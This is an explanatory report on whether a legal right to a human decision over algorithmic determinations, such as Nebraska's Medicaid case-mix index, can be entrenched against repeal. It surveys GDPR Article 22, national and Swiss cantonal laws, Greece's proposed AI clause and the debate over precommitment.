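# Entrenching a right to a human decision against future repeal

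## What a right to a human decision is and what it means to entrench it

A right to a human decision is a legal guarantee that an identified human being, not an automated system alone, decides a matter that seriously affects a person, such as a prison sentence, a dismissal or the refusal of a benefit. Entrenching a legal rule means making it harder to repeal than an ordinary statute, usually by writing it into a constitution that is hard to amend. Entrenching such a right raises the question of whether a society can guarantee human decisions in a way that a later government cannot undo.

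A case from Nebraska illustrates what the right would change. Doug Straub is 45, cannot speak or walk, and is fed by caregivers through a tube. For twenty years the state classed his needs as "high" and paid for his own aide at his day programme through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people who are poor or disabled. In 2025 Nebraska's Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS) began to assess people with developmental disabilities using interRAI, a standardised questionnaire whose answers an algorithm converts into a number called the case-mix index. Straub's index was 1.06, which put him in the intermediate tier (0.76 to 1.23), one tier lower than before. He lost about half the funding for his day programme, the Flatwater Free Press reported in *Benefits slashed*, and now shares an aide with two other people. His father says Straub's abilities have not changed in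 decades.

People were involved at almost every stage. An assessor filled in the questionnaire, and the department heard the family's appeal in two sessions of two hours each. The family's lawyer asked whether the corrections under discussion would move Straub back to the high tier, and was told they would not. Another man's index was 1.23, which is 0.01 below the high tier. His father listed 49 errors and the department changed several answers, but the index did not change. By the end of January 2026 the department had closed 107 appeals without reversing any of its determinations. It upheld 61, and the other 46 appeals were withdrawn or dismissed. DHHS points out that the 46 include cases in which staff adjusted the assessment before the hearing.

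In the state's favor, more than half of the roughly 3,400 people already receiving this support kept the same funding, about a quarter moved up, and DHHS credits the new system with letting 717 more people in. Almost 600 lost funding by the spring. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), citing an NBC News investigation, put the number at nearly 900 by September. But Straub's complaint would stand even if the index were right for most people, because his family never found anyone who could look at him and depart from the index's number.

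A right to a human decision would require a particular official to consider Straub's situation, with the freedom to place him in a different tier from the one the index indicated. It would not forbid the questionnaire or the index, and the official might still rule against him.

Arkansas has used both arrangements in one programme. According to The Markup (2020), before 2016 a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of home care the state would pay for. After that, an algorithm calculated the hours from a survey. Dobbs, a recipient with cerebral palsy, had been getting eight hours of help a day. A press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database says that an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her she would get about four. When she protested, the assessor said, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me." Both the nurse and the assessor met the person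 concerned, but only the nurse decided the hours.

### Four meanings of the phrase

People use "a right to a human decision" to mean at least four different guarantees, and a government can grant a weak one while calling it by the same name as a stronger one.

In the strongest sense of the right, a human makes the decision, and nothing happens to the person until that human has acted. The nurse in Arkansas fits this description. At the opposite extreme, a family in India lost its ration card because a database had not linked it to the national biometric identity system. Chaudhary (2026) uses this case in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* to argue for a constitutional right, and on his account no official ever considered the matter. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the AI ethics guidelines that many governments have adopted, distinguishes two forms of this guarantee.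 The law may exclude machines from a type of decision altogether, or it may let each person opt out of the machine and ask for a human. The opt-out is easier to lose, since a company can make customers waive it when they accept its terms.

A right of review is weaker because the machine's result stands unless the affected person asks a human to look at it again, and that person may be ill, frightened or short of money. Straub's father had to appeal within ten days if he wanted the old funding to continue during the appeal. Nebraska has since made some reviews automatic. Under a law passed in April 2026, the department must carry out an immediate supervisory review of any assessment that lowers a person's tier before the reduction becomes final, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Health and Human Services Session Review 2026* (2026). How much this helps someone like Straub depends on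 whether the supervisor may depart from the index or can only check that the assessor filled in the form properly.

Under a human veto, someone watches the system's results and can block any of them without anyone having to file an appeal. But a result takes effect unless that person objects, so the faster results arrive, the more of them take effect simply because nobody objected. A veto also protects some people better than others. Blocking a dismissal keeps the worker in the job, but when the refusal of a benefit is blocked, the applicant still gets nothing until someone grants the benefit.

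The last meaning is that a human, or an organisation run by humans, answers for the outcome. Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer quoted in the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, states the principle: "A Medicaid agency cannot evade their responsibilities through the use of an algorithm." A fully automated decision can meet this requirement, because no one needs to have looked at the case as long as someone pays or resigns when it goes wrong.

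Every automated system involves people, who chose the questions and set the thresholds, so the law professor Aziz Huq suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that claims about the right are really about when a human takes part. Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly looks for human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", where the loop is the running process in which the system produces its decisions. A usable definition therefore has to specify when a human must take part, and the last act before the loss is the moment that matters most to the person affected.

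### A sample clause

The following text is this report's own illustration, not the law of any country:

> No one may be deprived of liberty, livelihood or a public benefit except by the decision of an identified human being who considered the case and had the power to decide otherwise.

The clause adopts the strongest of the four meanings, and the word "identified" adds some of the last one, because a person with a name can be made to explain. It leaves machines a good deal of room. Software may advise the official, and it may grant a benefit or recommend a prisoner's release with no human present, since the clause covers only losses. (By comparison, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the best-known existing provision, applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing".)

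Two words in the clause, "deprived" and "livelihood", would soon cause disputes. A court could read "deprived" narrowly, so that it protects someone whose benefit stops but not someone whose first application is refused. The broader reading, which covers both, fits the clause's purpose better. "Livelihood" covers dismissal by a private employer, but constitutional rights in some countries, such as the United States, mostly restrain the state. Huq gives this as one reason for limiting his study to state action. Drafters who want the clause to bind companies would do well to say so expressly.

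The final words, "had the power to decide otherwise", matter most. Nicholas Bessey, another Nebraskan, saw his annual budget fall from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19 after an interRAI assessment. According to the court petition on his behalf, published by the National Health Law Program (2026), Tony Green, director of the state's Division of Developmental Disabilities, entered the order upholding the cut on 14 January 2026. The order therefore came from an identified human being. But the petition also quotes the order's reasoning that Bessey had not shown that changing any of his answers "would affect his funding level". If that was the only question the director could consider, he had no power to decide otherwise, and the order would breach the sample clause despite his signature. If he could have set a higher budget and chose not to, the order satisfies the clause and Bessey has lost. The two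 situations look the same from the outside, which is a serious weakness in any clause of this type.

### Means of entrenchment

Nebraska's new supervisory review is part of an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can delete it the same way this one passed it. Huq deliberately leaves aside whether a right to a human decision should be statutory, constitutional or based on a treaty, because he is asking whether anything justifies the right at all (he concludes that a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" would be better). For people who already want the right, though, its legal form matters a great deal, because it determines what a hostile successor must do to remove it.

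The most common obstacle to a new government repealing a law like the sample clause is a supermajority requirement, which demands a vote larger than half, such as three-fifths or two-thirds. Germany's Basic Law requires two-thirds in both chambers for any amendment. Requiring a second vote in the next parliament adds delay. Sweden's legislature must adopt a constitutional amendment twice in identical words, with a general election in between, which gives voters a chance to remove the people who proposed it. A referendum puts the question to voters directly, as Ireland does for every constitutional amendment.

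An unamendable clause, also called an eternity clause, goes further and bars any majority, however large, from changing a given provision. The Basic Law protects the principle of human dignity this way.

All of these protections share a loophole. If repealing the clause takes a two-thirds vote but changing the amendment rule takes only a simple majority, a government with a simple majority can lower the threshold and then repeal the clause. Double entrenchment closes this loophole by protecting the amendment rule as well. For example, South Africa's constitution requires a 75 per cent vote in the National Assembly to change its founding values, and the same vote to change the provision that sets this requirement.

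The remaining two devices, court review and treaties, rely on people outside the legislature. Under court review, judges refuse to apply statutes that conflict with the clause. In some countries, including India, they may also strike down an amendment that parliament passed by the correct procedure if it destroys a fundamental feature of the constitution. Lawyers call such an amendment an unconstitutional constitutional amendment. A treaty makes the clause a promise to other states. A national parliament cannot repeal that promise on its own, but the government can often withdraw from the treaty after giving notice.

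### Five ways the clause can fail

Most of these devices guard against repeal, in which the government gathers the required votes, or first weakens the rule that requires them, and removes the text.

The other four leave the text unchanged. In lawful circumvention, the government obeys every word of the constitution but avoids the clause's effect. It might relabel a public benefit as a discretionary gift, so that withdrawing it does not count as "depriving" anyone, or fill the constitutional court with judges who accept the relabelling. Political scientists call such moves constitutional hardball when they follow the written rules but break the shared understandings that made those rules work. In suspension, the government declares an emergency and sets the right aside for its duration, which may then grow longer. Setting the right aside in this way is known as derogation.

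In empty compliance, the government keeps the procedure, but a named official rubber-stamps each machine result, either without real consideration or without any real ability to refuse. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* accuses American benefit agencies of something close to this, "keeping the form and skipping the substance". They send a notice, but the reason on it is a code that nobody can contest. In open disobedience, the government lets machines decide and continues to do so after a court rules against it.

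A two-thirds rule does little to prevent any of these four, because none of them requires an amendment, and the same is true of double entrenchment. A clause that is almost impossible to repeal can therefore still fail to protect anyone.

### Formal power and actual power

The last two failures stem from a difference between formal power, which is what the law entitles someone to do, and actual power, which is what they can make happen. The officials who heard the Nebraska appeals presumably had the formal power to reverse a determination, but they never did so in the 61 cases they ruled on. We cannot tell from the figures alone whether the software left them nothing to decide or whether they honestly agreed with it every time.

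The same gap exists at the top of the state. A constitutional court may have the formal power to order a prisoner's release, but it has no guards of its own. The order works because a minister passes it on and a warder unlocks the door, and because both expect trouble if they don't. Part of that trouble has come from the population. Rulers have needed people's work, taxes, military service and everyday obedience, and a population that can withhold these has some power to punish a government for ignoring its own constitution. How much this helps keep governments within the law is disputed.

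Entrenchment adds to formal power, but whether it adds to actual power depends on who is willing and able to act when a ruler ignores the text. If machines came to do most of the work and fighting, a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny would threaten the rulers who command the machines and the companies or families who own them much less. No state is in that position today. The central question is whether any legal protection, however well entrenched, would hold against such rulers and owners.

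The sample clause would preserve a little of the ruler's old dependence on the population's cooperation. Every imprisonment and every dismissal would require a person willing to make the decision, and people sometimes refuse. But a ruler who no longer needs the population's labour can also act without that person's consent, unless something other than the population's cooperation forces him to wait for it.

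## Existing rights to a human decision and attempts to put them in constitutions

France adopted a right to a human decision in January 1978, as part of its first data-protection law. The law prohibited judges from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. This looser rule spread to a European directive in 1995 and then to the GDPR, which has applied across the EU since May 2018.

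In June 2018 the French parliament relaxed the rule for officials. Public authorities may now leave an individual decision entirely to an algorithm if it uses no sensitive data and they can explain to the person how it worked. A human must still decide any administrative appeal. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, accepted the change but barred algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's supervision. An ordinary statute had created the right to a human decision forty years earlier, and another ordinary statute allowed the state to replace that decision with human review.

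### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The refusal of a benefit or a loan would normally qualify. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests that a person has to invoke it. The court confirmed this reading in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

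An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list human intervention among them.

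Under the exception for national law, a parliament that wants to let machines refuse benefits can permit this by ordinary statute, as France did in 2018, without any change to the GDPR. Article 22 therefore binds legislatures, which entrenchment is meant to restrain, much less firmly than it binds companies and officials.

The sample clause has no such exception. It also omits the word "solely", which has caused trouble since 1978. Article 22 does not apply to a decision with enough human involvement, and courts and regulators have had to work out how much is enough. Under the sample clause, the test is whether a person considered the case and could have decided otherwise.

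### How ordinary legislation has weakened the right

Brazil lost its guarantee of human review before the law containing it took effect. The General Data Protection Law of August 2018 allowed people to ask for a natural person to review any decision a machine alone had made about them. That December, President Michel Temer deleted the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. When Congress did so in 2019, it restored human review and left the details to the data-protection authority. The new president, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed the restored provision in July 2019, saying it would burden companies, and Congress did not override him.

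Brazilians can still request a review of an automated decision, but the review may also be automated. Congress needed only an ordinary majority to enact human review in 2018, whereas overriding the veto required an absolute majority of all members in both houses.

While Britain was in the EU, Parliament could not drop Article 22 without breaching EU law. Britain kept the article when it left, but a simple majority in Parliament was then enough to repeal it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Most automated decisions are now lawful as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain human intervention, so for these decisions the right has become a right to review. A general restriction remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

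The British act improves on the GDPR in one respect. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so, as written, a signature alone should not be enough. But a minister may issue regulations stating which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, subject to a vote in each House. A later government could use that power to declare minimal involvement sufficient without repealing the right.

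In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights organisations, describes the present rule as "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The Commission's draft would have replaced it with a list of conditions under which an organisation may automate decisions. It would also have loosened the contract exception. At present, a bank that could easily have a clerk decide on loans will struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the draft, the availability of a clerk would no longer count against the bank. The Commission presented this as a clarification. Some businesses might fairly argue that a rule doesn't protect people if nobody can apply it with confidence, but the change would let a company automate a decision simply because it preferred to.

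The member states have not taken up the idea so far. Their first draft compromise, from early 2026, kept the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council, where the member states' governments meet, agreed its negotiating position. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists Article 22 among the changes the Council wants to the GDPR, so the proposal is probably still not part of the Council's position.

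It could still return, because the Council has to negotiate with the Commission, which proposed it, and with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the package, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 applies in its original form until a new regulation changes it.

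This episode shows an incidental advantage of EU law, which is that no national government can change the GDPR alone. To change it, the Commission needs a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of the member states, normally 55 per cent of them with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above ordinary EU legislation. It protects personal data and gives people a right of access to their own, but it does not mention human decisions.

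A legislature can also weaken a right by amending another law that the right depends on. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps a right to human review of certain automated decisions. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, points out that these workers and their representatives also rely on the GDPR for information and evidence. If the EU narrowed that access, workers would keep the right to human review but would find it harder to show what had gone wrong.

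Ordinary legislative majorities also extend these rights. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill to limit automated dismissals in October 2025, but in September 2026 the state adopted a law against dismissals decided by AI alone. The law binds employers directly, but a later legislature can repeal it with a majority in each house and the governor's signature.

### Digital integrity in Geneva and Neuchâtel

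Two Swiss cantons have put new digital rights in their constitutions. Each canton has its own constitution, and voters must approve every amendment. Geneva's voters approved a right to "digital integrity" on 18 June 2023, with about 94 per cent in favour. The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) reported that Neuchâtel followed on 24 November 2024, with 91.51 per cent in favour on a turnout of 28.74 per cent.

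The idea came from Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party. He argues that people should have digital rights because they are people, not merely because they own data. Both constitutions list the same four components, and neither text requires a human to make any decision. The components are protection against the abusive processing of data about a person's digital life, security in the digital space, a right to an offline life, and a right to be forgotten.

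The right to an offline life comes closest to a right to a human decision. The committee that drafted the article explains in Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Rapport de la commission législative au Grand Conseil* (2024) that this right includes access to human contact within the administration. But people can have human contact without getting a human decision. Dobbs had contact with the assessor in Arkansas who told her what the computer was showing, and she still lost hours of care. The committee also wrote that its text did not directly cover artificial intelligence, which the canton might deal with separately.

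A court could perhaps develop more from these words. In Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, said that judges would work out the meaning of digital integrity over time and that nobody would want a rigid definition while technology changes so fast. That is a reasonable defence of broad drafting, but a judge in Neuchâtel who wanted to find a right to a human decision in Article 10a would have to overcome the committee's own statement about AI.

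Neuchâtel's committee also expected the new right to have modest practical effects. The right binds only the canton, since data processing by companies is a federal matter, and the committee expected no changes to legislation in the short term. The data-protection commissioner, whom the committee consulted, complained that he had the equivalent of 1.8 full-time posts to supervise all data processing by cantonal and municipal bodies. He suggested that enforcing the existing rules more effectively might also protect people better.

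In 2023, the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, refused to pursue a similar amendment to the federal constitution. One member, Damien Cottier, called the proposed right "more symbolic than useful".

### Zurich's vote on judgment by machine

Zurich's voters considered a much more direct text. The Pirate Party collected well over the 6,000 signatures it needed for an initiative that listed six rights, among them "a right not to be judged by a machine". The party submitted it as a general proposal, so the cantonal council would have had to draft the constitutional article if the initiative passed.

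The German verb in the initiative, *beurteilen*, means to assess as well as to judge, so taken literally the initiative covers more than the sample clause. Under Zurich's wording, Straub could have objected to Nebraska's case-mix index itself, which the sample clause would let an official consult. The cantonal authorities read the initiative this broadly, as a general ban on automated decision systems and AI, and objected that it would restrict the administration's freedom to act.

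The cantonal government also considered existing rights sufficient and warned of the cost of limiting automation and of running paper and digital services side by side. It pointed out that a canton cannot regulate dealings between private parties, so voters might expect the canton to protect them from companies when it had no power to do so. On 12 May 2025 the cantonal council rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5. It then adopted a counter-proposal by 100 votes to 75, after its committee had backed it by 8 to 7.

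The counter-proposal, whose full text appears in Zürcher Kantonsrat's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die kantonale Volksinitiative* (2025), kept a weaker right to a human decision. Decisions that restrict constitutional rights would "as a rule" come from a natural person and not exclusively from an algorithm.

Three gaps in that sentence would have mattered in practice. It covered only decisions that restrict constitutional rights, and a cut in someone's care hours may not restrict any. "As a rule" allowed exceptions without limiting what they could be or who could make them. "Not exclusively" had the same problem as "solely" in Article 22, because an official who signs whatever the system produces has arguably taken part. The sample clause avoids these gaps, but the council's majority left them in to give the administration room to automate.

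On 30 November 2025 the voters rejected both the initiative, with 74.61 per cent against, and the counter-proposal, with 55.63 per cent against, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Turnout was about 46 per cent. The ballot also asked which text should prevail if both passed, and 72.06 per cent chose the counter-proposal. The cantonal government declared the result final on 17 December.

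Zurich's voters had to accept or reject six rights together, including a right not to be monitored, measured or analysed, so a person who wanted human decisions might still have voted no. Political support also differed between cantons. Almost every party supported digital integrity in Geneva and Neuchâtel, whereas in Zurich the government opposed both texts. The results therefore do not establish that voters like digital rights only until someone proposes a real limit on machines. Still, the counter-proposal lost the referendum even though it was a fairly mild guarantee backed by a majority of the cantonal council. The popular vote requirement, which would have protected the right from repeal by a later council, kept it out of the constitution.

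### Greece's proposed Article 5B

Greece is considering adding a clause on AI to its national constitution. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented it to his party's lawmakers in May 2026, along with dozens of other amendments. The Associated Press (2026) translated its opening words as "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The rest of the sentence calls for reducing AI's risks and making full use of its advantages.

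Article 110 of the Greek constitution requires two successive parliaments to approve an amendment, with an election in between. The first parliament decides which provisions need revision, in two ballots at least a month apart, and the second decides whether to adopt the changes. A proposal needs at least 180 of the 300 votes, a three-fifths majority, in either one of the parliaments and at least 151 in the other.

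Article 5B received 161 votes in the first ballot and 161 again in the second, on 16 September 2026, when 95 members voted against and 37 voted "present". That was enough to send the proposal to the next parliament. But because it received fewer than 180 votes in the outgoing parliament, it will pass only if at least 180 members of the next one vote for it.

The 37 "present" votes make success possible. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) explains that in this procedure such a vote means declining to take a position for now, rather than rejecting the proposal. If those members had voted in favour, the article would have had 198 votes. However, the election will change the numbers, and parties that withheld support in September may ask for something in return for it, such as better wording, since the next parliament also votes on the final text.

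The article most needs better wording. It doesn't mention a human decision-maker, and it gives individuals no specific claim. If a Greek ministry let software refuse disability benefits with no official involved, it could argue that the savings served the prosperity of society, much as Nebraska's DHHS points to the additional people it admitted. A court might find that the system harmed individual freedom, but it would have to derive the requirement of a human decision from other parts of the constitution.

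If Greece adopts Article 5B, a later government will find it hard to remove. Removal would again require two parliaments and the same majorities, and the constitution allows no new revision until five years after the last one. Article 110 forbids any amendment to some neighbouring provisions, such as the clause on human dignity and the right to develop one's personality freely, but this ban would not cover Article 5B.

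Two American texts, Minnesota Senate bill SF 4114 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, have aims other than a right to a human decision. The Pro-Human AI Declaration binds no legislature because it is only a declaration.

### What it would take to repeal each guarantee

The votes below are those needed to repeal the text itself. In several cases, a government could get much of the same effect without that many votes, through an exception or a regulation.

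| Instrument | What it guarantees | Who can repeal it | Required vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, as amended | No court assessment of behaviour based on an automated profile; a human decision on administrative appeals | French parliament, within the limits of EU law | Ordinary majority |
| GDPR Article 22 | No seriously harmful or otherwise significant decision by machine alone, with three exceptions | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Majority in Parliament and qualified majority of member states |
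| Brazil's data-protection law, after 2019 | Review of automated decisions, not necessarily by a human | Congress, subject to the president's veto | Ordinary majority; absolute majority in both houses to override a veto |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human intervention on request after most significant automated decisions | UK Parliament | Simple majority |
| California's law of September 2026 | No dismissal decided by AI alone | State legislature and governor | Majority in each house, plus signature |
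| Geneva Article 21A and Neuchâtel Article 10a | Digital integrity, including an offline life; no human decision | Voters of the canton | Majority in a referendum |
| Zurich counter-proposal, rejected in 2025 | Would have required a human, "as a rule", for decisions restricting constitutional rights | Voters of the canton, had it passed | Majority in a referendum |
| Greek Article 5B, not yet adopted | AI must serve freedom and prosperity; no human decision | Two successive parliaments, once adopted | 180 of 300 votes in one and 151 in the other |

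## Arguments for and against placing the right beyond ordinary repeal

Someone can believe that human officials should decide on prison sentences and benefits, and still think a later parliament should be free to change this by an ordinary vote. Most writers on the right to a human decision discuss only whether the right is good. The dispute over whether one majority should make it hard for the next to repeal a right is separate and much older.

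### Whether the right is worth having

Huq tests the usual justifications for the right and finds that none works. On accuracy, he says American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level, and do not promise each person a correct result. By that standard, machines often do better than people. In one study he cites, the share of released domestic-violence defendants who offended again could have fallen from 20 to 10 per cent if an algorithm had chosen whom to release. Adding a human afterwards can make the results worse. Probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate on the whole, and after the Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion over sentences in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply.

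People may also want to take part in the decision. Huq replies that a hearing before a hurried official who dislikes you can be more humiliating than a machine's result, and that the wish for a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". The Nebraska appeals give him some support, since the four hours of hearings that Straub's family had made no difference.

The argument from reasons is harder to dismiss. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman applying for housing assistance, and the mistake came to light only because one official took the trouble to look. Huq accepts that this was wrong but doubts that a right of appeal to a human is the remedy. He argues that undeserving applicants will appeal too, and that wealth and education will influence who does. Where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, he adds, new reasons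 cannot change the outcome, and correcting the database would help everyone in it. But this last argument assumes that the list is a good one. Part of Bessey's complaint in Nebraska was that only facts that moved his index counted.

Finally, a machine may seem to violate people's dignity by treating them as members of a statistical group. Huq answers that human officials generalise too, and that statistics are a sound basis for predictions such as whether a defendant will return for trial. He is more concerned about the state using them to blame someone for a past act. If it punishes people because others like them usually commit the offence, staying innocent does not protect them, and the punishment no longer deters. Huq treats deterrence as the state's interest, not the individual's. That seems hasty, because an innocent person in prison has a stronger complaint than the state does. He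 also accepts that machines are unsuited, at least for now, to decisions with a moral component, which make up much of the work of criminal courts.

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's conclusion and argues for the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He observes that eBay customers who have had a dispute handled by the company's automated tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Someone who has waited years for an official to rule on a benefits claim might well prefer a machine. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions.

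Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that where a machine outperforms people, the law should sometimes require its use and even forbid humans to intervene. Aviation has such a rule, which lets aircraft fly only a thousand feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot. She also supports clearing the criminal records of people who qualify automatically, without an application. The sample clause permits both, because it covers only losses. The clause would conflict with her proposal if a legislature made a machine's refusal of a benefit final.

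On the other side, the international lawyer Yuval Shany argued in December 2023, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, that the right was well on its way to becoming a universal human right. An African Union treaty containing a version of it had entered into force that June, and a Chinese law of 2021 lets people reject certain decisions made solely by machine. But in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They record how lawmakers have justified the right, and Huq claims that those justifications are poor.

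In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), Shany argues on moral grounds that a machine reduces a person to a set of data and that people may find it humiliating to live under its authority. Huq would say that others find officials more humiliating. If dignity depends on how people feel about it, the natural remedy is to let each person choose, and Shany mostly agrees. He would let people opt out of machine decisions or challenge them before a human, and would normally respect a clear preference for the machine. He makes an exception for criminal cases and for life-and-death decisions in healthcare. He says consent should not be enough there because close human involvement matters to society, but he doesn't explain in any detail why it matters.

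Adam-Prassl is more pessimistic about the right as it stands. In 2026 he compared Article 22 with its proposed aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concluded that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency by other means, including new ways to shape automated systems and contest their results. Some of the failure may come from the word "solely" in Article 22. But changing that word wouldn't stop human reviewers from deferring to machines, and if the right fails mainly for that reason, entrenching it would preserve a right that doesn't work.

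### Deciders who can refuse

These authors mostly leave aside an argument that doesn't depend on humans deciding well. A government that wants to imprison its critics needs someone to order each imprisonment. Any of these people might refuse, delay, warn the victim or talk to a journalist. Most will not, but the government can't be sure who will, so it has a reason to demand less of them. If software makes the decisions, the government needs only the cooperation of whoever controls it. Developers can build systems that decline certain orders, but an owner can usually have those systems changed.

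Huq comes close to this when he describes the right as friction on state action. Machine decisions make each use of a state power easier, and he accepts that there might be an obligation to keep humans involved in lethal drone strikes if this reduced the number of strikes without seriously harming the war effort. He doubts, though, that giving rights to scattered individuals does much against concentrated power. That is a fair criticism of a right that each person must invoke, but it has less force against a prohibition such as the sample clause, which requires a human decider even if the prisoner never complains.

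History suggests that refusal helps in some cases and fails badly in others. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. But in 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered his men the chance to step aside before they massacred the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. Others found ways to avoid shooting later that day, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

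A human decision-maker who is free to refuse can also use that freedom to discriminate. Some of the studies Huq cites found that racial disparities in federal sentences widened after judges regained discretion.

I think the refusal argument would hold even if machines decided more accurately than people, because accuracy only measures how well a system finds what someone has told it to find. A system that identifies members of a banned trade union with 99 per cent accuracy is worse for those members than one that guesses. The argument therefore becomes more important as machines improve, at least where the government's aim is the problem.

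Under a decent government, however, the human requirement does some harm every year. Suppose, for illustration, that it causes 100 additional wrong decisions a year, and that the chance of an abusive government in any given year is one in fifty. Refusals by human deciders would then have to prevent about 5,000 comparable wrongs in each abusive year to offset that harm. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the comparison shows why the case for human deciders is much stronger for imprisonment, where the possible abuse is enormous, than for a parking fine.

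The ruler may also choose the deciders. The words "considered the case" in the sample clause should stop one loyal official from signing ten thousand detention orders in an afternoon, but they wouldn't stop a government from recruiting a few hundred loyal officials. The deciders' ability to refuse is a useful check only if there are many of them and they are hard to replace.

### Binding later majorities

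Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses its standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Justifying constitutional limits as precommitment requires several premises.

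One argument for entrenching the right is that a majority can foresee the temptation to repeal it. That seems true here, because a government that automates the refusal of benefits sees the savings immediately, while the people it wrongly refuses are scattered and often ill or poor. In Brazil, Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement for human review because of the burden on companies.

The majority must also have reason to trust its present judgment more than its later one. Ulysses had such a reason because he knew the Sirens' song would derange him. A later parliament frightened by a terrorist attack might be similarly impaired, but one persuaded by Huq's arguments to repeal the right would not be.

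The rule also has to hold when the temptation comes, and do less damage than it prevents. Unlike the ropes that held Ulysses, the judges and officials who uphold a constitution may give in to the temptation themselves.

The last premise of the analogy is that the people who make the rule are the people it binds. Jeremy Waldron attacks this premise in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People disagree in good faith about rights, and when one side entrenches its view, it mostly binds its opponents and people not yet born. Waldron imagines a woman torn between faith and doubt who settles on faith, locks up her sceptical books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return and she asks for the key, it is far from clear that the friend should refuse, because she is still rational and has only changed her mind. Elster himself conceded in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitution-makers are often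 trying to bind others.

Stephen Holmes's essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) gives the best answer to the complaint that entrenchment binds later generations. It argues that constitutional rules give later majorities powers as well as limits. A parliament that had to settle from scratch how to hold elections would have little time to govern, and voters can't change their minds effectively if the government can silence the opposition. This supports entrenching a right to a human decision before imprisonment, because a government that can jail opponents by software threatens the next election. The argument gives little support to entrenching the right for decisions about someone's tier of care funding.

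Waldron's objection is also weaker against some forms of entrenchment than others. If a two-thirds rule protects the clause, 60 per cent of today's voters may be unable to remove something an earlier generation adopted. A referendum requirement leaves the choice with a majority of today's voters and mainly prevents the government from making it for them.

In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that an American legislature should be able to protect an ordinary statute against repeal by a simple majority, which the traditional view forbids. They question whether entrenchment is unusual, pointing out that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money and signing long contracts, and that nobody thinks this destroys democracy. On their view, a legislature could pass the sample clause as a statute and require a two-thirds vote to repeal it.

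The obvious danger of entrenchment is that a party with 51 per cent of the votes could require later legislatures to find 67 per cent to repeal the right. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that a legislature should also need a supermajority to entrench a rule. That would remove much of the unfairness, but it would make entrenchment far less useful to supporters of human decisions, who have often struggled to win even ordinary majorities.

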